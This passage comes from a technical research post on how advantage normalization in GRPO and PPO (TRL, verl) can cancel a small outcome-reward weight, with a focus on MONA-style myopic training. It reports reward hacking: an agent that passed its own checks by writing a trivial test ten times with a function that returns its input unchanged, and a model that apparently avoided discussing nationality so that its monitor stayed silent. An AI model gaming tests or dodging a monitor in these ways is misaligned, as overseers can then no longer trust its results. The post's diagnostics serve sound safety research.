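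For PPO, verl normalizes advantages over all tokens in the batch, so longer responses have more influence on the mean and spread.

TRL also has a "batch" setting, which subtracts the group's mean but divides by the spread of the whole batch. The divisor depends on whether the code measures that spread before or after subtracting the means. Suppose approval is constant within each group, at 0.9 for half of the prompts and 0.5 for the other half. If TRL measures the spread of the raw rewards, as Hugging Face's description suggests, the difference between prompts keeps the divisor at about 0.2. A variant of REINFORCE++ in verl subtracts the group means first and measures the spread of what is left. This removes the difference between prompts, so only the outcome reward contributes to the divisor.

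The table gives the effective weight in this example, with *w* = 0.05 and two successes in every group of eight:

| Normalization | Where it applies | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group spread | Default for GRPO in TRL and verl | 2.16 to 2.31 |
| Group mean, then spread of the centered rewards in the batch | REINFORCE++ variant in verl | 2.31 |
| Accurate critic, then batch normalization | PPO in verl | 2.31 |
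| Group mean, spread of the raw rewards in the batch | "Batch" setting in TRL | 0.25 |
| Group mean, no division | Optional in TRL and verl | 0.05 |

Libraries may use different normalizations for the same named algorithm. AReaL's *grpo series*, the documentation of another training library, describes GRPO's original DeepSeekMath formulation as using the batch mean and batch spread, but *DeepSeekMath* normalizes within groups. Published recipes also vary. For example, *Klear-Reasoner* uses the bare group spread, while *Qwen-Planner-Agent* uses the floor.

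Users of verl can also choose GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. It takes a list of reward components and an optional list of weights, which all default to 1. A user who wants the outcome to count less has to set its weight in that list. If the scoring function multiplies the outcome by 0.05 instead, dividing by the outcome's own spread cancels that factor. With the default weights, the outcome then counts as much as approval wherever both vary.

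TRL uses no KL penalty by default. Hugging Face cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO, and notes that leaving it out has become common. Without the penalty, when approval is tied, a small *w* only slows the outcome's influence, even with mean-centering.

### A recipe that adds process and outcome rewards

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, used verl to train agents with a reward that resembles approval plus outcome. Programs check an agent's intermediate results, for example whether an equation holds or whether a quotation appears in the source, and credit the score to the step that produced the result. These process scores, *p<sub>t</sub>*, add up to at most 1 per attempt. The final answer earns an outcome reward *o* at the last step, *T*:

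$$r_t = w\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,o + (1-w)\,p_t$$

Each step also gets credit for all later rewards, so this is not myopic training as MONA defines it. For GRPO, Xu and colleagues first add the two kinds of reward, then normalize over the attempts at the same prompt that reach the same step.

They derive the cancellation themselves and treat it as a benefit. If all the attempts in a group have the same outcome, the advantage of attempt *i* at step *t* is

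$$A_{i,t} = \frac{S_{i,t} - \bar{S}_t}{\sigma_{S,t} + \epsilon/(1-w)}$$

*S<sub>i,t</sub>* is the sum of the attempt's process scores from step *t* onward. The weight 1 − *w* remains only in the term containing ε. The process scores can therefore produce a full-size update in groups where every answer is correct, even though outcome rewards alone would give those groups zero advantages. Likewise, when the remaining process scores are tied, *w* cancels and the outcome alone determines the advantages.

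Xu and colleagues train on the outcome alone for 50 updates, then draw a new random weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each group. When all attempts in a group tie on either term, the draw has little effect, because weights of 0.05 and 0.95 give nearly the same advantages. With four attempts per prompt and an average success rate of 58%, at least 14% of groups have tied outcomes.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the process scores raised a 4B model's accuracy from 57.7% to 60.2% with GRPO. With PPO, which normalizes over the batch, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.6%. Training can still produce good results with an enlarged secondary signal when that signal measures something the designer wants. The nearly equal gains suggest that the benefit did not depend on dividing by the group's spread, although the training settings list only one random seed.

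### Small terms in the MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with a policy-gradient algorithm and a second language model that estimated values. They describe parts of the procedure as proprietary and do not say whether it normalized rewards or advantages.

This omission leaves it unclear whether the factor of 0.1 on the reward for tests has any effect in the test-writing task. MONA training splits each episode into separate one-step episodes, so the factor can only make the updates from the test-writing step smaller, not trade tests off against code within a step. If the procedure divided by the spread of rewards across alternative tests for the same problem, the factor would cancel and test-writing would get full-size updates. If it divided by a spread shared with the code-writing steps, the factor would still make the test-writing updates smaller.

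The ordinary agent in the same task shows how a tiny term can decide between two solutions when the main term is tied. The reward for code was the fraction of tests passed, minus 0.002 for each character. After about 500 training steps, the agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and a function that returned its input unchanged. A call to Python's sorting function would have passed the same tests, but its eight extra characters would have lowered the reward by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty probably strengthened this behaviour. Group normalization would turn the 0.016 difference into a full-size advantage, but a small advantage could also produce the behaviour if it recurred often enough during training.

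In the loan task, the step-level term barely varied. For the summary-writing step, ordinary reinforcement learning is equivalent to a mixed reward with *w* = 1, where approval is the monitor's penalty and the outcome is +1 or −1. The penalty averaged less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation cannot have exceeded 0.045. The outcome's standard deviation at 70% accuracy is 0.92. If the two are uncorrelated, the outcome supplied more than 99.7% of the reward's variance, and would still have supplied at least half with *w* = 0.05.

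There were so few penalties that accidentally reversing their sign could change little. However, approval was flat only because the model avoided discussing nationality. The monitor's instructions assign a penalty of at least 0.7 to a summary that discusses nationality explicitly, so the spread in approval would have risen quickly if the model had started to do so.

In the camera grid world, approval varied, but only slightly. Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from the value function of a policy that solves the task as intended, and each move carries a penalty of 0.01. A wasted move therefore lowers approval by only 0.01, although the approval scores are close to 1. If a designer added an outcome reward with *w* = 0.05, a success would outweigh four wasted moves. The influence of *w* depends on its size relative to the typical difference in approval between alternative steps, which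 can be far smaller than the scores.

### Why Heath's results do not isolate normalization

Farquhar and colleagues ran their PPO experiments in the grid world with Stable-Baselines3, which by default normalizes advantages within each minibatch. Heath added reward normalization with VecNormalize. In the main new runs, the approval reward was the difference between the outputs of two classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking.

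Heath's best run used a one-step horizon and 1,536 training steps, and its agent behaved as intended in 11.9% of cases. In the data the MONA researchers released, the MONA agent did so in 99.9% of cases and the ordinary agent in 7.7%.

The comparison is weak evidence about normalization because Heath took the ordinary and MONA figures from the released data and did not retrain those agents with the new code. The new runs differed from the old ones in reward normalization, but also in the source of approval, the length of training, the network and the number of parallel environments. Heath also points out that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, in which case the agent would have learned neither the task nor the hack. Reward normalization may also have had little effect, because a common factor on all the rewards mostly cancels if PPO normalizes the advantages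 afterwards, as Stable-Baselines3 does by default.

### Logging the spread of each term

Anyone training with GRPO can compute each group's effective weight as *w*/(σ<sub>r</sub> + ε), because the code already calculates σ<sub>r</sub>. With batch normalization, the divisor is the spread of the advantages before normalization. The effective weight can be many times larger in one group than in another, so its distribution is more informative than its average.

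Explaining a high value also requires the within-group standard deviations of approval (σ<sub>a</sub>) and the outcome (σ<sub>o</sub>), and their covariance. These give the outcome share and the fraction of flat-approval groups. Counting only exact ties as flat is too strict, because the outcome already contributes more variance than approval in any group where σ<sub>a</sub> is below *w*σ<sub>o</sub>.

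TRL's standard metrics do not show how often the outcome alone determines a group's advantages. They include the standard deviation of each reward function, the standard deviation of the total reward over the full batch, and the fraction of samples whose group has no reward spread. A group with equal approval and different outcomes does have a reward spread, so the last metric leaves it out. In the earlier example with an approval rate of 99%, this metric would be about 9%, even though the outcome alone determines the advantages in 83% of groups. The batch-wide standard deviation can also be well above zero when rewards are equal within every group, for example when one prompt's responses all have an approval of 0.9 and another's all have 0.5.

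Wang's logs had a similar gap. They held only batch averages, although the code could have recorded how much the prediction reward and the penalty for invalid actions each contributed to the spread.

Even complete logs can mislead in two ways:

- **Noise in approval.** If a judge's scores vary randomly by 0.05, the outcome share in the earlier group of eight is only 16%, which looks safe even though the judge has no real preference. Scoring the same steps twice would expose this, because random differences do not repeat. A consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer steps, would repeat and still look like a real preference.
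- **Behaviour the policy has not tried.** The logs cover only the steps that the current policy produces. In the loan task they would show flat approval, but they could not show whether the monitor is blind or the model is avoiding what it penalizes.

### Removing the outcome from a saved batch

A more direct check is to take a saved batch and calculate how much of each advantage comes from the outcome. For GRPO, that part is

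$$\frac{w\,(o_i - \bar{o})}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Measuring each reward's contribution to an update requires the divisor used in training. If the trainer sets *w* to zero and normalizes again, the divisor changes too. In the near-tie between approval scores of 0.901 and 0.900, approval's advantage gap would rise from 0.046 to 2.0, and approval would appear to have driven an update that came almost entirely from the outcome.

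With PPO, the critic has also learned to predict the outcome. If the trainer removes *w·o* from the rewards but keeps the critic's prediction, each advantage still contains −*w·p̂*, where *p̂* is the predicted chance of success. Subtracting the batch mean removes this term only if *p̂* is the same across the batch. A separate critic for each reward term would avoid the problem.

The trainer can then compute one policy gradient from the outcome part of the advantages and another from the rest. By default, TRL makes one update per batch of samples, so clipping has no effect and the two gradients add up to the full gradient. A large outcome gradient in a single batch may be mostly noise. Averaging over many batches reduces that noise and preserves any consistent push toward a behaviour.

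If this check uses only the final batches, a trainer could wrongly conclude that the outcome reward played no role in training. By then, every attempt may use an approved hack and succeed, so outcomes no longer vary and the outcome reward contributes nothing. The check needs batches from the whole run, especially from the period when approval is already high but success is still uncertain.

### Training again with a different weight

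The check that takes the most compute is to repeat the run with *w* changed tenfold, as Wang did with the prediction reward. If normalization cancels the weight, then once approval has become flat, an agent trained with *w* = 0.005 should pursue outcomes about as strongly as one trained with *w* = 0.05. Lowering the weight is a cleaner test than raising it, because at *w* = 0.5 a success outweighs an approval difference of 0.4, which could change the agent's behavior whatever normalization is used.

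Similar results at both weights would not prove that dividing by the standard deviation is responsible. Adam can also restore small gradients to nearly full size, and without a KL penalty even a weak incentive can eventually determine the model's behaviour. Repeating both runs with only mean-centering would help distinguish these explanations. If the weight then affects the results, the division is the likely cause. A run with *w* = 0 would show how much of the behaviour appears without any outcome reward.

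Different results at the two weights would not rule out the effect either, because *w* still matters in groups where approval varies. A run can depend on *w* early in training and stop depending on it as approval saturates, so the trainer should compare the runs at several points.

The comparison also needs a measure that a hack cannot improve, which rules out success rate because an approved hack raises it. In the test-writing task, the score on held-out tests would work, since it fell while the observed reward rose. Each weight also needs several random seeds. Three of Wang's runs that differed only in their seed, none of which collapsed, finished at 48.9%, 60.4% and 76.0%. Differences that large could hide a real effect of the weight or be mistaken for one.
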